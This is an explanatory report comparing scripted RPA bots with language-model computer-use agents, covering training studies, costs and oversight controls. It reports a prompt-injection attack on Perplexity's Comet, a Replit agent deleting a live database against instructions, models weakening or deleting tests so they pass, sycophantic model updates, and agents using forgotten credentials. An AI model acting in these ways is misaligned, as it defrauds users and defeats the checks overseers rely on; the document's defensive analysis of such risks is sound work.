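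The same study shows that MiniWoB++ scores can hide real differences between models. On one group of its tasks, GPT-4o scored 64.3% and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 66.1%. On a group from WorkArena, a set of tasks in ServiceNow's business software, GPT-4o scored 55.7% and GPT-4o-mini scored 28.6%. MiniWoB++ tasks usually take two to five steps, so a stronger model has few chances to show that it can plan or recover from mistakes. Developers of leading models therefore compare them on longer tasks in real software, such as those in OSWorld. MiniWoB++ is still useful for cheap experiments on training methods.

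### Reinforcement learning returns

Vattikonda and colleagues used it for such an experiment. They first trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to imitate successful demonstrations by a model with 70 billion, then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning.

The practice used a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the other six earn −1. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each success has an advantage of (1 + 0.5) ÷ 0.87 = 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so sparse rewards are still a problem.

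The small model's success rate on new versions of its MiniWoB++ training tasks rose from 29.5% to 43.5% with reinforcement learning alone, 55.2% with cloning alone and 67.2% with both. The large model that had taught it scored 63.2%. On WorkArena, reinforcement learning alone made no real difference on new versions of the training tasks (8.3% before, 8.0% after) and raised success on unfamiliar tasks only from 4.2% to 11.5%. Combining the two methods raised success to 35.4% on new versions of the training tasks and 28.8% on unfamiliar ones, but left 14 of the 33 tasks unsolved. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, also found that cloning first was important when the only reward was for success or failure. Humphreys and colleagues' main finding thus also held for pretrained models.

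To train agents for the wider web, researchers need more varied sites than these. Live sites are slow, and many block automated visitors. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) returned to recorded web traffic, which *World of Bits* had used. A recording often fails on replay because the browser's requests contain times and session codes that change on every visit. Their software identifies these parts and ignores them when it looks for the stored reply. They kept 15,600 tasks that an existing agent could complete on the recorded sites. This ensures that the tasks are possible but excludes any that were too hard for that agent.

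Kar and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write more than 2,500 websites. They specified a skill to practise, a type of business and a visual style for each, because otherwise the sites looked much alike. Agents trained only on these sites did better than agents trained only on recordings on two of three live tests.

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, used a coding agent to rebuild real websites from screenshots, with databases, for an average of $3.60 each. They fine-tuned web agents on the agents' own successful attempts. This is behavioral cloning in which the agent provides its own demonstrations, and the reward is used only to select which attempts to keep.

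Scoring thousands of varied tasks is harder than scoring MiniWoB. Kar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge each attempt from screenshots, and its verdicts matched human judgments 88% of the time. Chae and colleagues generated programs that check the answer against the site's database, but human reviewers judged only 76% of these programs correct. Most of the errors occurred because resetting a site changed its data, and the researchers say that rerunning the programs reveals these errors.

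Both groups tested their agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. Kar and colleagues' training raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 28.6% to 39.2%. Chae and colleagues, who left out sites that blocked their agents, improved one smaller model from 13% to 20% and another from 11% to 25%. An older collection of demonstrations helped the second model almost as much, but Chae and colleagues attribute that to overlap between the collection and the test.

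Much of the improvement on simulated sites carried over to live ones. Kar and colleagues' model gained 13.7 percentage points on simulated sites it had not seen in training and an average of 10.8 points on three live tests. But it completed only 35.6% of the live tasks, compared with 70.6% of the simulated ones.

The table compares their method with CC-Net's.

| | CC-Net, 2022 | Weblica, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
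| Starting point | Untrained network | Pretrained vision and language model |
| Demonstrations | 2.4 million by people | 51,700 by a larger model |
| Training tasks | 104 kinds, with many variations | 20,000, half on recorded sites and half on invented ones |
| Input | Small screenshot and DOM | Full-size screenshot and web address |
| Reward | Exact check by the page | Verdict of a language model |
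| Test | The same kinds of task | Live and invented websites |

The new simulations still leave out some of what makes real sites difficult. Kar and colleagues skip animations to save time, and their invented sites have no server behind them. Each task also has a fixed goal, so nobody corrects the agent or changes the request halfway through.

Two other projects address limits of fixed website copies. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains a model to predict how web pages respond to actions. The agent practises on the predicted pages and also learns from recorded demonstrations. It needs no website during this practice, but it could learn something false from a wrong prediction. *TimeWarp* (2026) addresses redesigns by providing several versions of the same sites. A person refines a plan for a task on one version, and a teacher agent follows it on the others, producing demonstrations of the same task on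 each design.

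## Scripted bots and language-model agents on the same tasks

Researchers have mostly compared web agents with each other or with people. A company that already runs bots needs to know whether an agent could do a bot's job, how often it would fail and what each run would cost.

In 2024, Wornow and colleagues built ECLAIR, a prototype that used GPT-4 in place of a script. They tested it on 30 tasks in two web applications, GitLab (for managing programming projects) and Magento (for running an online shop), and chose tasks that an earlier GPT-4 agent had failed. ECLAIR completed 40% of them with step-by-step written instructions and 17% without. With instructions, GPT-4 proposed the right next step 92% of the time, but it often failed to match the step to an element on the page. For example, it could not find the "profile button" when the page's code labelled the icon as an image. ECLAIR was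 not ready to replace a bot, but GPT-4 was good at writing the instructions, and 93% of its write-ups were good enough to follow when it had screenshots and a log of clicks from a person doing the task.

### UiPath against Claude Sonnet 4

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, tested UiPath and Anthropic's computer-use tool (with Claude Sonnet 4) on three practice tasks for RPA developers. The first was to copy employees' details from a spreadsheet into a web form whose boxes move after every entry. The second was to watch a simulated share price and report when it fell below $70. The third was to collect data on four invoices from a web table and pictures of the invoices, and write it to a file.

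| | Moving form | Share price | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath, successful runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agent, successful runs | 0 of 1 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| UiPath, time per run | 140 seconds | 54 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Agent, time per run | – | 110 seconds | 203 seconds |
| UiPath, set-up time | 40 minutes | 38 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Agent, set-up time | – | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |

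The agent failed on the form because its software kept freezing. Until then, it found the right box every time, even though the boxes moved. The UiPath script also handled the moving boxes, which shows that a script can deal with a change its developer knows about in advance. On the invoices, the agent sometimes opened a spreadsheet program for no reason, and those runs usually failed.

UiPath was clearly faster, but the evidence that it was more reliable is weaker. The difference in success rate was not statistically significant on either of the two repeated tasks. When the tasks are pooled, UiPath succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and the agent in 15 of 20, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 20.

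The set-up times come from one developer who built each automation once. UiPath's 240 minutes include an hour spent learning about text recognition and another hour correcting a mistake. Without those two hours, UiPath still took eight times as long to set up as the agent. The agent's first instructions for the invoice task worked poorly, so the researchers had Claude rewrite them.

### The laboratory portal

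Schulz and colleagues ran an agent alongside the fixed script that downloaded breast-scan reports. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. It covered the same patients as the script and applied the same rules about which reports to collect.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Reports found, first round | 71 of 71 | 66 of 71 |
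| Reports found, a week later | 71 of 71 | 71 of 71 |
| Wrong documents collected, both rounds | 5 | 11 |

The share of reports the agent found therefore rose from 93% to 100% in a week, although nobody had changed the task. Schulz and colleagues traced the script's five wrong documents to a fault in its code, which sometimes made the script read the wrong part of the page or a part that was still loading. They corrected the code and did not see the fault again. They could not explain why the agent had missed five reports.

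The paper also states that both programs collected every expected report for 100% of registered patients. This is hard to reconcile with the five missed reports, since at least one patient must have been incomplete in the first round. Patients may have been counted as complete if either round succeeded, but the paper does not explain the figure.

The portal's layout stayed the same throughout, so the study did not test whether agents can cope with a redesign, which is the main advantage people expect from them. Both experiments used models well behind those of late 2026.

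### What newer models can do

Current agents attempt much longer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 47% less time per task. Partial credit makes a large difference to such scores. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that scored 72.8% on the same benchmark with partial credit but fully completed only 28.0% of the tasks. It completed 22.4% of the tasks in all three attempts.

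Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Most of a bot's work is much simpler than these tasks, however, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same models would enter invoices.

### What happens after a redesign

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested agents on a real interface change by running 180 tasks written for GitLab version 15 on versions 16 and 18, which have different layouts and page code. Agents that started from scratch did better on the newer versions than on version 15. This supports the claim that agents can cope with a redesign, although the best of them completed only about 61% of the tasks on version 18.

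Agents that relied on notes from the old version did worse. The table shows success on version 18.

| Agent | Starting afresh | With notes from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The first two agents had stored details such as the identifiers of particular buttons, which no longer matched. SKILL.nb, the researchers' own system, stores each step as a purpose, a plain-language instruction and, for some steps, a piece of code. It checks the page before and after running the code. If a check fails, the agent follows the instruction instead. For the invoice form, the code might type the amount into the box with the id `amount`, and the instruction might be "enter the total including tax".

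On a separate set of 258 difficult tasks that involved no redesign, SKILL.nb succeeded 38.4% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a version that used only code and 33.3% for one that used only plain language. El Hattami and colleagues did not test an ordinary RPA script on the new versions of GitLab, so their results do not show how much better the agents would have done than a bot.

*REBASE* (2026) found a similar problem with app updates. Agents that followed steps recorded before an update succeeded 10.1 percentage points less often than agents with no recordings. In 62.2% of cases, a step that the update had broken could still run because the app still had an element with the right label and type. The action then led to the wrong screen, and the problem showed about three steps later. An agent with a stored procedure can therefore make the same kind of silent error as a bot.

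Slow agents can act too late, after the screen has changed. In a test from *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), the agent has to enter a security code that changes while the agent is deciding what to do. The code changed from 5858 to 2860, and the agent typed 5858. Programs on mainframe terminals had the opposite problem of acting before the screen had finished changing.

### Fixed tools and model-written scripts

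A company can combine the two methods and use the model only where a script works poorly. In Schulz and colleagues' hybrid agent, the model logged in, searched for the patient and opened each report, while a fixed program checked and downloaded the document. The instructions forbade the model from extracting the report itself. An invoice agent could work the same way, with the model navigating to the form and a fixed program typing the amount and comparing it with the saved record.

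The opposite arrangement is a fixed workflow that calls a model at certain steps. In *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote such a workflow from a request. The workflow read a company's business lines from a spreadsheet and used a model to classify each as serving consumers or other businesses. For consumer lines it posted the profit to a chat channel, and for the others a model wrote an email to the manager. The paper describes only this case and gives no success rate. Although the workflow was fixed, the email printed in the paper claims that customer feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive", which is not in the paper's description of that business line.

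In a third design, the model writes a script that then runs with little or no help from it. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) estimates the saving for a five-step task that a company repeats 500 times. An agent that calls the model at every step would make 2,500 calls and cost about $150, while writing the script would take one call and cost less than $0.10. The $150 is calculated rather than measured, and Chundru works for Selfotix, an automation company. The model produced a usable script in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting data from web pages and 8 of 10 attempts at filling in forms. A person reviews each script before it runs. If a selector later breaks, the design calls the model again to find a new one, but Chundru did not measure how often this would happen.

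One successful run is a poor basis for a script, because it contains only one set of values. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRPA*, deal with this by testing each script on several examples:

1. An agent does the task once, choosing each action from what is on the screen.
2. A second model replaces actions such as "click element 2" with descriptions such as "find the editable field labelled password".
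3. A third model writes a script from these actions.
4. The system runs the script on up to three examples of the task. If it fails, the agent takes over at that point and finishes the task, and the third model uses the agent's solution to correct the script.

In one case, the script had to create a note with a given file name. The name in the first example ended in ".md", so the script treated every name as ending in ".md". It failed on the second example, where the name ended in ".txt", and the corrected version handled both. An RPA developer who turns a recording into a script has to find such assumptions by hand.

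On a set of tasks in Android apps using GPT-5, the scripts alone succeeded 70.7% of the time and the agent 74.1%, but the scripts used about 4% as many tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for). When the system used the agent wherever it had no fully tested script, success rose to 75.9%. Chen and colleagues estimate that a script saves as much as it cost to write after about four runs. But in a test with the older GPT-4.1, only 53% of task types produced a script that passed all its checks.

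Suh and colleagues measured whether such scripts succeed every time, which matters more to a company than a single success. Their scripts still call small models to find a button or check the state of the screen. The table shows results on 361 tasks from the original OSWorld.

| | Success in a single run | Success in all three runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra as agent | 55.9% | 34.6% | $0.48 |
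| Script written from its runs | 53.6% | 50.4% | $0.007 |
| Claude Opus 5 as agent | 74.1% | 68.4% | $2.09 |
| Script written from its runs | 72.9% | 72.0% | $0.010 |

The scripts were about as good as the agents in a single run, more consistent over three, and three to five times faster. But they did less well when the task changed. Suh and colleagues wrote scripts for variations of 40 tasks, with different dates or file names, and then tried them on the originals. Only 55% of the scripts succeeded in all three runs. On the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the scripts averaged 970 lines and fully completed 16.8% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 22.4% for the agent.

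Suh and colleagues also tested a safeguard, a model that looks at the screen before each important step and can stop the script. They started correct scripts from unexpected screens, which produced 24 steps that the safeguard should have blocked. One model let 17 through. Another let through only six, but it stopped between 9% and 25% of correct runs, depending on the test.

In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), models repairing website tests sometimes weakened a check or deleted the whole test, because the system measured success by whether the tests passed. A self-healing selector can pick the wrong box, but a model that can edit the whole script could also remove the check that the net amount and the tax add up to the total.

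### Agents that don't use the screen

If a program has an API, an agent may not need the screen. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, a business management system. The browser agent clicked and typed on web pages. The terminal agent wrote commands and short programs that called the API. The tool agent chose from a list of ready-made operations, such as creating a particular kind of record. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average model cost per task.

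| Model | Browser | Terminal | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

The terminal agent was much cheaper than the browser agent with all four models. It was about as successful with three of them and clearly more successful with Gemini. The tool agents did badly mainly because their tool lists lacked operations the tasks needed. When the researchers replaced the list with one general tool that could make any API call, most of the gap disappeared. The terminal agent's advantage therefore comes more from unrestricted access to the API than from the terminal.

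Some tasks are still better done through the browser. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and the browser agent did this in two clicks. The terminal agent sent a request that appeared to succeed but had no effect, because the feature depends on data stored in the browser. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, each agent solved more than 50 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, all of which the other had failed. An agent with both a browser and a terminal did no better than either agent alone with Sonnet, because it used the browser too much. With Opus, it reached an overall success rate of 81.4%, at $2.22 per task.

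These findings weaken one of the original arguments for RPA. Chappell argued that many processes would never justify the cost of an API project, but a terminal agent writes the connection itself, often for less than a dollar. The agent still needs an API, and the accounting system in the invoice example doesn't have one, so the company would have to use its screens. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three systems, and the tasks were simple, mostly needing only a few API calls.

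### When an agent is cheaper than a script

An agent costs less to set up but more to run, so it is cheaper only up to a certain number of runs:

break-even runs = extra set-up cost of the script ÷ extra cost per run of the agent

In Průcha and colleagues' invoice task, the UiPath script took 225 minutes longer to set up than the agent, which comes to $300 at $80 an hour. The agent cost about $0.28 per run, so if the script costs almost nothing to run, the agent is cheaper for about the first 1,070 runs.

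But the agent failed in four runs out of ten. If somebody notices every failure and a clerk then enters that run's four invoices by hand, at four minutes each and $30 an hour, each failure costs $8, or an average of $3.20 per run. This raises the agent's cost to $3.48 per run and lowers the break-even point to 86 runs.

The earlier cost model for the invoice bot gives a fuller comparison for a process that runs all year. The script's fixed costs were $22,000 a year. Suppose the agent's fixed costs are $6,000 a year, for a virtual machine and for writing and testing its instructions, and the language model costs $0.50 per invoice. Exceptions take a clerk the same amount of time in both cases.

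| | Fixed cost per year | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $0 | $2.00 |
| Script, with 5% of entries checked | $22,000 | $0.345 |
| Agent, with 5% of entries checked | $6,000 | $0.845 |
| Agent, with every entry checked | $6,000 | $1.70 |

If the agent is reliable enough to need only light checking, it is the cheapest choice for between about 5,200 and 32,000 invoices a year. A clerk is cheaper below that range, and a script is cheaper above it. Van der Aalst once assigned roughly this middle ground to RPA.

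If a clerk has to check every entry, the agent is never the cheapest option. The clerk alone costs less up to 13,300 invoices, and the script costs less beyond that. With these figures, the agent is the cheapest option at some volume only if the clerk checks fewer than about five entries in six.

Using a model to write scripts lowers the maximum volume at which an agent is cheaper than a script. Suh and colleagues' scripts recovered their cost after three to 27 runs, but that calculation covers only payments for models, and a company would also have to pay somebody to test the script. If writing scripts this way cut the cost of building the invoice bot from $10,000 to $2,000 a year, the script would become cheaper than a lightly checked agent at 16,000 invoices instead of 32,000.

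Cheaper models again widen the range of invoice volumes at which an agent is the cheapest choice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results from fewer output tokens, which lowers the cost of each run. At $0.05 per invoice, a lightly checked agent would remain cheaper than the original script up to 320,000 invoices a year. But if a clerk had to check every entry, even a free model would be the cheapest choice only between 7,500 and 18,700 invoices a year.

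## Which bot controls still work for computer-use agents

A manager who approves an invoice bot's script approves nearly everything the bot will do, because the script specifies each box and button, and any case it does not cover goes to a clerk. With a computer-use agent, the manager approves an instruction, such as "enter the invoices in this mailbox", and an account for the agent to use. The model then chooses the clicks during each run, so it could take any action that the account permits.

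Users also see less of what happens. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, compares 22 systems and finds that vendors' switch from the label "copilot" to "agent" reflects a real change. A copilot typically asks the user to confirm each step, while an agent plans and carries out several steps and shows the user only the outcome.

### Hidden instructions, model updates and improvisation

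A scripted bot keeps its commands separate from the data it handles. If an invoice contains the sentence "Change our bank account to the one below", the bot ignores it or copies it into a field. A language model receives the manager's instruction and the text of the invoice together, and may follow either. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by putting instructions in text that the agent will read.

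In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack on Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity. They hid instructions in a comment on a public forum. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it looked up the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted both in a reply. Newer models may resist more of these attacks, but a fraudster can keep trying. If one attempt in 200 works, someone who sends 200 differently worded invoices has a 63% chance of at least one success.

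Model updates can also change an agent's behaviour when nobody has edited the workflow, because the model usually runs on an AI company's servers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. An invoice agent with the same fault might accept a supplier's claim that no purchase order was needed.

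A company can often choose a fixed version of a model, but it has to test a replacement when the AI company eventually retires that version. A small test can miss a low error rate. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong would still enter 300 test invoices correctly about one time in 20. At 340 invoices a day, that agent would create three or four wrong records.

An agent may also improvise where a bot would stop. If a supplier is missing from the accounts, a bot reports an exception, whereas an agent might choose the supplier with the most similar name or create a new one. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database, although the user had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

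*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it does not cover prompt injection. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but note that the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

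### The established controls

| Control | With an agent | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Carries over | A record of the person for whom the agent acts |
| Shutdown | Carries over | A way to stop any other agents it has started |
| Output sampling | Carries over, but finds fewer errors | Automatic checks on every record |
| Least privilege | Needs altering | Narrower permissions, checked at each action |
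| Segregation of duties | Needs altering | A review of who can write text that the agent reads |
| Logs | Need altering | The model version and what was on the screen |
| Change approval | Loses much of its force | Repeated tests, including after model updates |
| Exception queue | Loses much of its force | Separate software that decides which cases need a person |

**Identity.** The case for separate accounts is the same for agents as for bots, and people are repeating the mistake of sharing credentials. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from NIST, the US standards institute, describes giving agents personal or company passwords as common practice. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

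**Permissions.** An agent might use any permission it has. GSA defended its bots by saying they could delete records only if somebody had programmed them to, but that defence does not apply to agents. According to NIST, agents can even find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

The institute has not settled how narrow an agent's permissions should be. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. One approach is to permit a single transaction, such as saving one invoice from Northfield Supplies for up to 1,000 within the next ten minutes. Standards for such detailed permissions exist, but they work through APIs. A computer-use agent that logs in through the screen can do whatever its account allows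 until the session ends. The company therefore needs a narrow role in the accounting system, which the vendor may not offer.

Segregation of duties through separate accounts still prevents one agent from both creating a supplier and paying it. But an outsider may be able to use an agent's permissions by persuading it to act, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. Six cyber security agencies from five countries give a hypothetical example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. Other agents trust the procurement agent's output, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted account performed every action.

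In the earlier fraud with two bots, the clerk only had to send documents that satisfied both scripts. With two agents, the clerk could also add a persuasive note. If both agents use the same model, a note that deceives one may well deceive the other. The company therefore also needs a check that does not depend on the model, such as requiring a matching purchase order.

**Logs and approval.** An investigator who has a bot's log and the matching version of its script can usually work out why the bot typed 250.00 into the "Net amount" box. An agent's log shows only that the agent typed it. Keeping the screenshot, the instruction and the model version lets the investigator rerun the case, although the agent may act differently the second time. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way. Secure storage can protect the record of an action, but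 it cannot show that the model's stated reason was the real one. Someone can still approve changes to the instruction, but an instruction reveals much less than a script does.

**Exceptions.** An exception queue works for bots because a bot stops when it meets a case its script doesn't cover. An agent that finds a way round the problem sends nothing to the queue, so a short queue may mean that problems are going unreported. Software outside the agent should send a case to a clerk if, for example, the supplier is new or the net amount and tax do not add up to the total.

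**Shutdown.** Disabling the account stops an agent from logging in again, as it does a bot. But some agents create others to handle parts of a task, and an administrator has to find and stop those too. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the Australian government wants agencies to also decommission an agent's stored memory, data and tools when they retire it.

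### How many errors a reviewer lets through

Suppose that an agent enters 340 invoices a day, or 85,000 in a year of 250 working days, and gets 2% of them wrong. That makes 1,700 wrong records. If clerks review a share *s* of all records and notice a share *d* of the errors in front of them, the number of wrong records that pass is

1,700 × (1 − s × d)

| Records reviewed | Reviewers notice 90% of errors | They notice 70% | They notice 33% |
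|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,620 | 1,640 | 1,670 |
| 20% | 1,390 | 1,460 | 1,590 |
| 100% | 170 | 510 | 1,140 |

Checking a 5% sample works much better for finding a bot's errors than an agent's. If a faulty script gets every invoice from one supplier wrong, there is a 95% chance that the sample will include at least one of the first 60, and a developer can then correct the script. An agent's mistakes may be scattered, and if they are, finding one does little to help find the others. The sample can still be used to estimate the agent's error rate.

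Checking every record catches more, but at two minutes each it takes about 2,800 hours a year, or one and a half full-time posts. It also depends on reviewers staying alert. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its pointer, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

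Reliable automation also makes people less watchful. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to do two tasks in a flight simulation by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about four-fifths of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant.

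Checking invoices is a different task, so the lower detection rates in the table are only illustrations. But they show how a better agent can produce a disappointing improvement. At a 2% error rate, the agent gets 1,700 records wrong a year, and reviewers who notice 90% of the errors miss 170. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the agent gets only 170 records wrong, but if reviewers relax and notice 33% of the errors, they miss 114. The agent makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get through falls by only a third.

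Asking for approval during the task has the same weakness. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login requests until the victim accepts one. AI companies are working on "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves in advance. These would restore some of the control a company gets from approving a script, but an agent held to its plan would be less able to handle surprises.

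A company can test its reviewers by adding a few known errors to the items they check and counting how many they find. It can also have them focus on new suppliers, changed bank details and large amounts, where a mistake would cost the most.

### What organisations do now

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, provide some of the best evidence of how people build these safeguards. They examined 6,003 public workflows that use language models on n8n, a platform where users automate tasks by connecting blocks on the screen. People had fixed at least part of the order of steps in most of these workflows, which therefore fall between scripted bots and agents that choose all their own steps.

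Only 1,829 of the workflows, or 30%, used any of the platform's error-handling features. In 684, or 11%, the researchers could link this error handling to a model's output. Most of the error handling consisted of simple settings. The workflows contained 1,854 steps that retried after a failure and 1,575 that passed on output even when data was missing, but only 111 that deliberately stopped the workflow with an error. A failed step stops an n8n workflow by default, so missing error handling matters more when a model returns a wrong answer in the right format than when a step crashes.

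The researchers also traced what happened to the models' output:

| Route from the model to an outside service | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through a branch, format check or similar logic | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Directly | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Through human approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| No such route found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Model step not traceable | 372 | 6.2% |

The 2.8% may be too high, since a workflow counted as having human approval if any of its routes included an approval step. But many public workflows are examples for others to adapt, and companies may add approval steps in their private versions. Some of the outside actions may also be harmless, such as saving a draft email.

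One of the workflows tracks invoices. It converts an uploaded invoice to text, and Anthropic's Claude extracts the values. Ordinary code then tidies the numbers, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. The design is sensible, but Tang and colleagues point out that the extracted values can pass the automatic checks without matching the original document.

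NIST has published draft guidance on agent identity, but in November it still described its demonstration project as planned. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It covers agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it offers little help to a supplier whose website receives visits from customers' agents.

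The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more restrictive and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays invoices would be hard to fit within that limit. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be reduced or dropped, as O2 did with its order checks. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* adds that organisations should keep human approval for high-impact actions and give an agent more autonomy only as they gain confidence in it.

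Vendors already sell some of the missing controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a product that controls an agent's identity, authority and access while the agent runs, with optional monitoring by hardware. IBM's *Agentic AI identity management* advertises a similar combination of agent identities, delegated permissions and audit records.

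### Whether an agent can be safer than a script

Some of the failures described earlier, real and invented, happened because a bot could not detect something odd, such as a repeated phone order, a new box labelled "Net amount" or a supplier that did not exist. A language model might have flagged any of these, so replacing a script with an agent could prevent some errors as well as introduce others.

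The evidence for this is limited. When Suh and colleagues tested models as a safeguard for scripts, the more cautious model blocked most of the steps it should have, but it also stopped some correct runs. At 340 invoices a day, its false alarms would send 31 to 85 good invoices to a clerk. At the laboratory portal, Schulz and colleagues' agent collected more wrong documents than the script did, although a current model might do better than the small one they used.

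These results better support using a model to check a script's work than using one to replace the script. A model that can only stop payments cannot send money to the wrong account, and its false alarms take up a clerk's time. It may still miss a fraud or follow a hidden instruction to approve one, so the company should keep the fixed checks that would catch the fraud without it.
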